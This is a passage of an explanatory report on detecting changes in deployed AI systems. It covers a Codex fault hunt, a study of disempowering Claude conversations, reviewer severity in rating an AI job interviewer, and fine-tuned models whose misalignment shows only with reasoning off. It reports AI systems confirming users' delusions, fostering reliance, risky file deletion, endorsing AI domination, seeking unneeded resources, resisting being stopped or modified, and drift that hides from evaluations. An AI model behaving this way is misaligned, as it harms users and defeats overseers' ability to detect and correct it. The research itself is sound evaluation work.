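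A change that affects only some customers may never reach a single tester's account. A right-or-wrong score also does not measure changes in tone or honesty. NinjaHawk acknowledges that the panel does not directly measure coding agents or long conversations, and concludes only that LiveNerf does not support the claim that Opus 5.5 has declined.

Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that a company can, with no fault or bad intent, set the quality of a hosted model through a control that buyers cannot see. A steady test score limits how much the quality could have changed this way, but only the company can inspect the control.

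### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI carried out such an internal inspection in autumn 2025, after user complaints about its coding agent Codex increased around the September 15 launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex. Neither the company's main product metrics nor its own use of Codex had given any immediate sign of a problem, according to the Codex team's October 31 report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

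The team first added a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI's staff switched to the same setup as customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. A dedicated group then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

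| Possible cause | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse performance; OpenAI removed it |
| Compaction of long sessions | More sessions used it over time, and results worsened with each use |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which was risky if something interrupted it |
| Long waits | The model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits |
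| A bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens | Answers could switch language mid-sentence; fewer than 0.25% of sessions affected |
| Changes to prompts, and web search | No contribution to a decline |
| Changes to the API | Two extra line breaks in requests, with no effect on performance |

OpenAI found several small problems and no single large one. Tibo attributes the complaints to these problems and to gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features such as compaction encouraged. The report does not state how much the old hardware or repeated compaction worsened the results, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how many of the complaints they explain.

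Changes in how people used Codex may account for some of the rest. Users were connecting more outside tools to it, while OpenAI's tests favored simple setups. A user who added tools could get worse results from the same model and reasonably conclude that the model had declined. However, the number of turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady for several weeks.

The investigation also missed at least one fault. In January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings, the developer John Zachary Fitch reported a problem that he had traced to a version of Codex released on October 1, 2025. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to other programs, which could then fall back to a different way of running without an obvious error message. The problem appeared only in released versions on certain computers. Fitch associates it with vague reports that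 Codex "feels slow", so it more plausibly explains complaints about speed than complaints about bad code.

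## Claude conversations that users rated highly and some later regretted

People complained about Claude Code and Codex because they could see that the work was bad. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice may discover a problem only after acting on the answer, or never. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

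Researchers found that Claude conversations with a clear potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

### Potential and actual harm

The paper calls the harm disempowerment. A conversation disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, a user asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude could confirm the suspicion without question, tell the user to put self-protection above communication, or write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

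A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They compared Claude to a doctor, who controls access to medicine and shapes how a patient understands an illness. That power creates a potential for harm even if the doctor uses it well. The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation showed a sign of it, such as the user expressing regret about a message or acting on a false belief.

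The conversations were a random sample from one week in December 2025, and AI models classified them without a person reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed the 93% that had little relevance to the question, such as requests for technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on each of the three measures. The table shows the results as shares of all 1.5 million conversations.

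| Measure | What a severe case looks like | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated value judgments | The user systematically relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Outsourced value-laden actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

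Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8%, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm in conversations where the potential for it was at least moderate. They found such signs in about one in ten of those conversations for distorted beliefs and one in fifty for outsourced actions. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

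### How reliable the classification is

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on the three measures and on four risk factors, such as emotional vulnerability. Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74% of the 350 labels and came within one level for 96%. Agreement within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since confusing "mild" with "moderate" moves a conversation across the threshold used in most of the study's analyses. The check on signs of actual harm was weaker still, because it relied on a handful of examples and the researchers found none for value judgments.

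A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, suspected that the false-positive rate could exceed the reported rates of severe cases. The validation cannot rule this out, because even a classifier that made no false severe ratings in 50 conversations could have a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. Opus 4.5 rated only 1 in 1,300 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so its false positives cannot be more common than that, but they could still make up a large share of those severe ratings.

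Summaries of the severe cases suggest many were real. In one group, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 exchanges. However, a model also wrote the summaries, which did not always match the transcripts. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

To study satisfaction, the researchers ran the same classification on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares the conversations of concern with that baseline.

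| Measure | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Delegated value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Outsourced value-laden actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users who appeared to have acted on a false belief still rated their conversations favorably. Most continued to hold the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Asking for ratings later would reveal this kind of harm only if the user had recognized it by then.

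The lower ratings for judgments and actions are less surprising given that regret was one of the main signs of actual harm on these two measures, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The result for value judgments also depends on a classifier that nobody had checked against a confirmed case. The study compares different conversations, so it does not show the same person giving a thumbs-up and regretting it later.

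The researchers analyzed each conversation only up to the message that the user rated, so any regret they found came before the rating. Regret rarely comes that early. A user who asks for a message to a former partner can rate the draft at once, but the reply may take days. To record the outcome, the user would have to return to the same conversation and rate a later message. Most ratings therefore reflect the draft rather than what happened after the user sent it.

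The high ratings also do not prove that users liked these conversations because of their potential for harm, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less directive answer. Cheng and colleagues' randomized experiments on flattery make it plausible that users did prefer validation in the conversations where Claude gave it. The experiments did not test whether people prefer getting a finished script over getting help writing their own.

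### What a preference model rewards

To use human choices in training, developers often build a preference model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and had Opus 4.5 judge which were disempowering. They then grouped the answers and kept the one in each group that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favored disempowering answers, their share among the winners would rise as the groups grew.

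The share hardly changed. On average the preference model was close to neutral, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. In one example, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers told the user to stop and eat. The one that gave a series of orders scored 0.838, while the one that ended by asking what seemed more doable scored −0.139.

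The example also shows that the label can be debatable, since a tired person who asks for a decision about lunch arguably loses nothing by getting one. The grader also sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason, which could have hidden a real preference. Taken at face value, the result suggests that training with this preference model would do little to discourage or encourage disempowering answers. Training directly on thumbs ratings would carry more risk, since users rated such conversations above average.

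### How reliance can grow without a bad answer

In some of the conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and users sent them almost unchanged and returned for the next instruction. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, uses the term "autonomy drift" for this gradual loss of independent judgment. A reviewer who saw any one of Claude's replies on its own might find nothing wrong with it, because helping a shy person write one message is ordinary assistance. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

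The change may also come from what users ask for. If people start asking for more finished messages and less help thinking a problem through, the service will produce more scripts without any change in Claude. Satisfaction might even rise, because people would be getting what they asked for.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes such growth with a simple formula:

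εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here εₜ is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice at round t, η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose the person starts by following 10% of the advice, with η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The share rises to 14% after one message, 44% after ten and 72% after thirty, though no single message adds more than 4.4 percentage points.

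In this model, a message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so a check for messages that change someone's behavior would miss it. Oberman also calculates when an advisor rewarded for approval in each round would gain by building reliance deliberately. In one example, the advisor gains in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen, so shorter test sessions would give false reassurance. These results come from a model that Oberman calls a caricature. It leaves out, for instance, people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

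An experiment at Google DeepMind offers some evidence that people change in this way. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Two groups used a model that was adapted to them, based on either a survey or summaries of their earlier sessions, while a control group used one that kept no information between days. In all three groups, participants came to feel closer to the model, found it more useful and grew more willing to follow its advice. Their ratings of its replies' appropriateness did not change.

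The shifts were small in each session, at 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations, and added up to roughly 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations from the first day to the last. No group went without AI, so part of the change may come from getting used to the study. About 10% of participants dropped out, and those who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave. Growing trust is not harmful in itself if the advice is good.

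Reliance on AI can form quickly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Compared with participants who used a neutral AI, those who used a flattering one moved closer to preferring its advice over that of friends and family. This difference appeared early and persisted.

### Whether Claude or its users changed

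Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the 14 months, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations by August 2025, then partly declined. Over the same 14 months, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% to 83.6%.

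Anyone who watched only the ratings would have concluded that the product was pleasing more users. They may have been right, because the concerning conversations were too few to explain the improvement. Even if the share of these conversations had risen from zero to 10% and users had given all of them a thumbs-up, the overall figure would have risen by only about 2.4 points. But no one could have told from the average that these conversations were becoming more common.

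The increase may partly reflect who gave ratings. If better models make fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers have a reason to click thumbs-down, and personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations. Software's share did fall. However, potentially harmful conversations also became more common within the six subject areas where they were most frequent, so the change in subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

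A change in users might explain more of the increase. Signs of vulnerability also became more common, especially signs of moderate vulnerability, which reached about 4% of rated conversations. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The data also don't show that a particular model was responsible for the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic also states that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude. If so, a sycophancy test would have shown improvement while the potential for harm in rated conversations was growing.

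The measures combine Claude's behavior with the user's, which makes the cause of a change harder to identify. For example, a conversation counts as severe for outsourced actions if the user hands over many decisions. An increase in such conversations could mean that Claude had become more directive or that people had begun to ask for more direction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends separately tracking a system's behavior, how people use it and the outcomes for users. The Claude study has little information about outcomes.

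Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may want to defer to an AI, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults also choose to rely on doctors and other experts. The LessWrong reader raised a separate concern that even good advice may weaken the habit of deciding for oneself, leaving it unclear whether such a conversation should count as helpful. A thumbs-up cannot settle either question because it does not show whether the user would still approve of relying on the AI a year later.

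### Anthropic's follow-up in April 2026

Anthropic next tried to change how Claude gives advice. The high rates of sycophancy that Willison quoted for conversations about spirituality and relationships come from Anthropic's analysis. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 38,000 requests for guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them. People disagreed with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they disagreed with it.

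Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7. To test the model, the company took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had Opus 4.7 continue them as if it had written the previous replies. In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Choosing conversations where earlier models had failed may have favored the newer model, and Anthropic could not determine how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

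Reducing sycophancy would solve only part of the problem, because users can also follow frank advice without thinking. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) responds to the disempowerment study with a course in which users experience such distortions and learn to recognize them. Its author has not yet shown whether the course works better than existing ones.

The follow-up also stopped at the end of each conversation. People mentioned having sought support elsewhere in 22% of cases, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what users did afterward. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, which could reveal consequences that don't appear in the transcripts or ratings.

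## An AI job interviewer rated by people for five months

Claude's users rated whichever conversations they chose, by their own standards. The company micro1 evaluated Zara, its AI job interviewer, more systematically. About every two weeks, paid reviewers scored a new batch of recorded interviews against the same checklist. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that the average score had almost no trend from March to August 2026, although the agent had apparently improved. A stricter reviewer had joined partway through, and their lower scores hid the improvement.

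### The data and the authors' ties to the company

Zara interviews candidates by voice and video. The study covers 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, dated March 29 to August 24. The checklist has nine parts: conversation structure, interruptions, response delay, speaking pace, coherence, audio-video sync, freezes, sound quality and interview outcome. Most of it covers whether the call worked properly, not whether Zara assessed candidates fairly.

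The score for each part is the share of its items that the agent passed, and the main index is the average of the nine scores. Zhang and Esposito express the index in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual recordings typically differ. Reviewers also flagged critical failures and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10. The study also uses the company's log of code changes, which lists three updates to the live agent, and its daily counts of support tickets.

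Zhang and Esposito have close ties to micro1. Esposito is the company's chief economist, according to *Mark Esposito*, a contributor profile from Tech Policy Press. He and Zhang, whom micro1 lists under Harvard University, had already written a paper with its founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari. That paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), argues that demand for human evaluation will persist because AI systems lose reliability as tasks and standards change. micro1 also sells such evaluation, offering in *Cortex for Enterprises* to "continuously monitor AI agents" for other businesses, so a finding that ratings soon go out of date helps its business. But Zhang and Esposito also report results that are awkward for a company selling evaluation, including that they cannot show the evaluations improved the agent.

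### How a stricter reviewer can hide an improvement

The study treats each score as the sum of three parts:

y = θ + γ + ε

Here y is the score of one interview. The agent's state, θ, is the score that a typical interview in that batch would get from a reference reviewer. The reviewer's severity, γ, is how far their scores differ from the reference reviewer's, and it is negative for a stricter reviewer. The noise, ε, covers everything else that makes one interview score higher than another. Severity is a standard concept in exam marking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity in exam marking can drift over time and needs monitoring.

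Suppose reviewer A scores every interview in the first month. Then reviewer B, who scores the same work 0.8 lower, joins and takes on a growing share of the interviews.

| | Agent's state | Share scored by B | Effect of B on the average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Month 2 | 0.2 | 25% | −0.2 | 0 |
| Month 3 | 0.4 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 |

The agent improves every month, but the average stays at zero. If B left after the third month, the average would rise by 0.4 even if the agent stayed the same.

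The solution is to have reviewers share batches. If A and B each score a random share of the same batch, the agent's state is the same for both, so the difference between their averages estimates the difference in their severity. The company can then subtract that estimate from B's scores.

The real data closely resemble the example. Rater A scored interviews in every batch, and Rater B, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. Between May 9 and August 10, the agent's score, adjusted for who did the scoring, rose by 0.48, but the change in raters lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw score rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month and the adjusted score by 0.102. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose slightly faster, by 0.124 a month. After smoothing out some of the noise, Zhang and Esposito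 estimate that the adjusted score rose by 0.53 in total, with a standard error of 0.07.

The date of an interview explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

No single correction would have made B's scores comparable with A's, because B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on response delay but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on whether the video had frozen. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches. The overall gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, a wider range than chance would explain. The adjustment is therefore more reliable for a trend over months than for the level of any one batch.

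### Changes that the index did not show

The share of interviews with a problem in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, but four of the nine parts showed no trend. Critical failures followed a different course from the index. Their estimated rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Around the April 12 update, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures became 4.7 percentage points more common. Someone who watched only the index would have considered that update a success. Zhang and Esposito recommend reporting the parts separately.

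Some of the critical failures may not have been the agent's fault. Sync problems accounted for 73% of them, and the recording system had a defect that could overwrite the start of an interview when a candidate reconnected. The company's summary showed no critical failures in the last batch of only 35 recordings. Even if the true rate were still 2.5%, a batch that small would contain none about 40% of the time.

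The checklist also missed a serious decline in a test version of the agent. Between May and early July, the reviewer's average impression of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. Similarly, OpenAI's expert testers had found the flattering GPT-4o slightly off even though its measured results were good. The problem never reached real candidates, but the records do not show whether the ratings or the engineers' own tests prevented that.

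### If all the reviewers change together

Comparing overlapping reviewers shows how they differ from each other, but not whether their standards all shifted in the same direction. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the scores they gave would have risen even if the agent had not improved. Zhang and Esposito assume this did not happen, which they find plausible because the checklist stayed the same.

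An experiment at Duke University shows why the assumption needs testing. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang (a different Zhang), Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They included one idea in both rounds without telling the participants. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance.

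Between the rounds, the team had tuned an AI system to choose ideas that matched the first ratings. Its apparent gains in the second round disappeared once the team subtracted the change in the repeated idea's rating. micro1 could check for a similar change in its reviewers by mixing some unlabeled recordings from March into the August batches. If the old recordings scored higher in August, the reviewers had become more lenient. Voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher over time, and a similar shift among micro1's reviewers would mean that the agent had improved by more than 0.53.

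Replacing people with a language model would not remove the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. On a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, average marks differed by up to 219 points between models, although all of them tracked human marks about equally well. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in every pair, by as much as 133 points. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes. Zhang and Esposito conclude that "a judge version is a rater", so a company that updates its automated grader needs to have the old and new versions grade some of the same work, as it would with a newly hired person.

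A change in the candidates could also have affected the scores. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals made up 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings don't include information about the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito could not adjust for either shift. They point out that most of the improvement came in areas the engineers had worked on, a pattern that a different mix of candidates alone would be unlikely to produce.

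### Movement between logged updates

A company could try to save money by evaluating its agent only after making a change to it. This works only if the change log accounts for most changes in the agent's behavior. To check, Zhang and Esposito modeled the agent's state as a quantity that takes a random step between batches. The step's variance grows by q for each week between batches, so longer gaps tend to produce larger steps.

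They estimated q from how much the adjusted scores varied between batches beyond what sampling noise would produce. They then repeated the estimate while allowing the state to jump by any amount across the three gaps that contained a logged update, so that the second estimate reflected only movement across gaps with no logged update.

The standard deviation of a week's movement was 0.075 with all the gaps included and 0.086 with the updates left out. If the updates had caused most of the movement, the second estimate would have been much smaller than the first. Both estimates are rough, so the small increase means little. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between May 21 and June 1, about seven weeks after the most recent logged update.

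Zhang and Esposito cannot tell what caused the change. Someone at micro1 may have changed a setting or prompt stored outside the code. The supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name, as can happen with OpenAI's aliases. The candidates may also have changed. Whatever the cause, a company that relied on its change log would not have known to test the agent again.

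### How long a rating stays informative

A rating becomes less informative as unexplained movement accumulates. Zhang and Esposito calculate how many weeks, s, pass before the uncertainty about the agent is as large as a change the company cares about:

s = (D² − P₀)/q

D is the size of that change. P₀ is the variance of the estimate right after the last evaluation, when some sampling noise remains, and q is the variance added each week. After s weeks, the total variance is P₀ + qs, and the formula gives the time when this equals D².

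For D, they used the 0.20 rise in the index around the April update, the largest change they saw around any update. The weekly standard deviation of 0.086 gives q = 0.0074, and their published forecasts imply that P₀ is roughly 0.003. The result is

s = (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074 = 5 weeks

At that point, if the model is right, there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent's true state differs from the last estimate by more than 0.20 in either direction. The time it takes to reach that point depends heavily on D because the formula squares it. A company that cared about changes of 0.10 would reach it in about one week, while one that cared only about changes of 0.40 would reach it in about 21 weeks.

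The five-week estimate is very imprecise because fourteen batches give little information about a variance. The 95% interval for q corresponds to anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that movement accumulates steadily, whereas most of the unexplained movement came in the late-May jump. When Zhang and Esposito also allowed for that jump, their best estimate of q fell to zero, although the data were still compatible with substantial movement. The five-week figure therefore should not be used to decide how long ratings of this or any other agent remain valid, since a sudden jump could make a rating obsolete the day after the evaluation, but a rating could also stay accurate for months if little changes.

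### How often to evaluate

The best interval between evaluations also depends on money. Frequent evaluation costs more, while infrequent evaluation leaves the company making decisions on old information. If sampling noise is small compared with the movement between evaluations, the average weekly cost is approximately

c/h + κqh/2

plus a constant that does not depend on the interval. Here h is the number of weeks between evaluations, c is the cost of one evaluation, and κ (kappa) is the weekly loss for each unit of squared error in the company's estimate of the agent's state. The second term contains h/2 because the rating is on average half an interval old. The total is lowest at

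h* = √(2c/(κq))

Suppose an evaluation costs $3,700 and κ is $250,000, so misjudging the agent by 0.20 standard deviations costs $10,000 a week. With q = 0.0074, the best interval between evaluations is two weeks.

| Weeks between evaluations | Evaluation cost per week | Loss from outdated ratings per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,700 | $925 | $4,625 |
| 2 | $1,850 | $1,850 | $3,700 |
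| 4 | $925 | $3,700 | $4,625 |
| 8 | $463 | $7,400 | $7,863 |

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the quantities that determine it. If the agent's variance grew four times as fast, the company should evaluate twice as often. Zhang and Esposito do not calculate the best interval for micro1, because they know neither the cost of a batch nor the loss from misjudging the agent. A company that also lacks these figures could still use the formula to see which of its guesses affects the interval most.

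The formula also depends on the company acting on what it learns. At micro1, results arrived about every two weeks, but the live agent received only three logged updates in five months. More frequent ratings would have helped little if the resulting repairs had to wait.

But a rating can be more valuable when time for repairs is limited. Zhang and Esposito give an example in which one of two possible faults is real and costs 10, and repairing either costs 1. A company that can repair both gains only 1 from knowing which fault is real, because it saves one unnecessary repair. A company with time for one repair gains 5, since it would otherwise pick the wrong fault half the time. A company that can repair neither gains nothing.

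### Support tickets as an outside check

Support tickets are a check that does not depend on the reviewers. Candidates filed about 46 tickets a day about interviews and 312 about other technical issues. From May 5 to September 17, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to the other technical tickets. Comparing the two helps to remove the effect of anything that changes both, such as heavier use of the site.

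The absolute number of interview tickets stayed roughly level while technical tickets grew and the number of interviews about doubled. Interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The result depends somewhat on the period. If the comparison ends on August 31, the relative decline is 8% a month and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

As with Claude, complaints are a selective signal. Many candidates who have a bad interview never file a ticket, and people hoping for a job may be especially reluctant to complain. Applicants without a referral, who made up a growing share, may have been more willing to complain, which would hide some of the improvement. Ticket counts began only in May, so they cannot confirm the rise in critical failures that reviewers recorded in April. Tickets and ratings both improved fairly steadily from June on, but any two steady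 trends in the same direction will appear to agree.

### Why the study cannot credit the evaluations

Even if the agent did improve, the evaluations may not have been the reason. micro1 evaluated the agent throughout the period, so there is no agent or period without evaluation to compare against. Engineers might have found the same faults through their own tests.

The change log does not show whether the ratings prompted repairs. None of its entries mentions an evaluation result. If they had, code changes might have clustered in the week after reviewers finished a batch, but 63% fell in that week, compared with 67% expected from random timing. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because Zhang and Esposito calculated that their test would usually miss such clustering even if every change had followed from a rating.

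The missing causal evidence also makes it hard to judge whether the program was worth its cost. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month. In September, micro1 received about 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If the evaluations caused the whole reduction, each avoided ticket cost $18. If each ticket costs an assumed $100, the evaluations would need to have caused about 18% of the reduction to pay for themselves. These figures leave out the engineers' time. September is also a favorable month to choose, since the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

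To measure the effect, Zhang and Esposito suggest that a company record which finding led to each code change and vary how intensively it evaluates the agent over time. Starting evaluation with one group of customers before another would not work, because both groups use the same agent, so a repair reaches them at the same time.

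## A retrained model whose answers hid the change

Nobody knew how much micro1's interviewer had changed, so nobody could check whether the reviewers' scores were accurate. Kaplan avoided this problem by deliberately changing two small open models in steps of known size. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. Even when three-quarters of the advice in its training was harmful, it behaved like a model trained on correct medical advice if reasoning was on, but the same weights produced much worse answers with reasoning off.

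The changes came from fine-tuning, which companies use to adapt a general model to tasks such as customer service or medical triage. Kaplan cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2026) as an example of how fine-tuning can affect unrelated tasks. A model that had learned to write insecure code asserted, in reply to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

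### Changes of known size

Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. For the 0% version of a model, every answer was correct. For the other versions, Kaplan replaced a share of the correct answers, up to 100%, with subtly harmful ones. Every version received the same amount of training, so a difference between two versions reflects the harmful answers rather than fine-tuning in general. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, went through the same process but does not reason before answering.

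Most of the test questions had nothing to do with medicine. Thirty tested for self-interest, such as whether the model would take resources or access that its task did not require. Only declining counted as aligned, meaning the kind of answer that safety training should produce. Another thirty tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests, which the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies.

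The main measure is

drift = aligned share of a version's answers − aligned share of the 0% version's answers

so a negative number means that harmful training made the model behave worse. As in the paired comparisons described earlier, Kaplan sets each answer beside the other version's answer to the same question in the same wording. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so they do not count as six independent pieces of evidence. In some comparisons, this similarity tripled the variance.

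For the null test, which compares a model with itself, Kaplan had every version answer every question twice. Across 40 model configurations, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between rounds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the randomness of the models' answers and at most 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

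The smallest change that the self-interest test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier comparisons. Detecting changes in much rarer behaviors takes far more data. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, the bound is 2.9 points in either direction, which rules out a large change. If it runs from −9.2 to +0.3, the bound is 9.2 points, so the comparison could have missed a large change.

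### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table shows drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: drift | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: drift | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
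| Llama: drift | 0 | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful medical answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen, reasoning off: harmful medical answers | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers shows the clearest contrast between having reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, its drift was 1.2 points, with a bound of 2.9, so it would have passed a test in that setting. With reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers to the self-interest questions was 30 points lower than the 0% version's. It also gave harmful medical advice about 20 times as often as it did with reasoning on. The measured rates of harmful medical advice are probably too low, because the classifier recognized only 77% of answers already known to be harmful.

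A second 75% version, trained from a different random starting point, also showed no detectable drift with reasoning on. The sudden change at 90% is less well established because Kaplan trained only one version each at 90%, 95% and 99%, though those three versions gave consistent results. A second grader, which scored replies from 1 to 7, also missed the drift in the 75% version when reasoning was on. About 97% of the 0% version's replies received the top score, which left little room for a difference to show.

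With reasoning on, one visible sign of retraining was that the model more often used up its 8,000-token allowance before answering. The original Qwen almost never did this, but the 0% version did so at least once on 30% of the test questions, and the 100% version on 40%. An operator who counted unfinished replies would have known that the model had changed. But correct advice caused most of the increase, so the count could not show whether the change was harmful.

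### Readings from inside the model

Kaplan also looked for the change inside the models, using a method and code from Nghiem and colleagues (2026). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers compare the activations for responses that show a trait, such as power seeking, with those for responses that don't, and find a direction that separates the two groups. They then give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and measure how far its activations have moved in that direction:

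reading = average of (h_after − h_before) · v

Here h is the list of activations for one prompt at a chosen layer, and v is the direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product keeps only the movement along v, so a change at right angles to v counts as zero. The average covers 115 prompts.

Qwen's power-seeking reading rose steadily with the harmful share of its training. At a harmful share of 25%, it had moved 20% of the way from the 0% version's reading to the 100% version's. It had moved 49% of the way at a share of 50%, and 71% at 75%. Self-interest drift with reasoning off was also at 71% of its full size when the harmful share was 75%.

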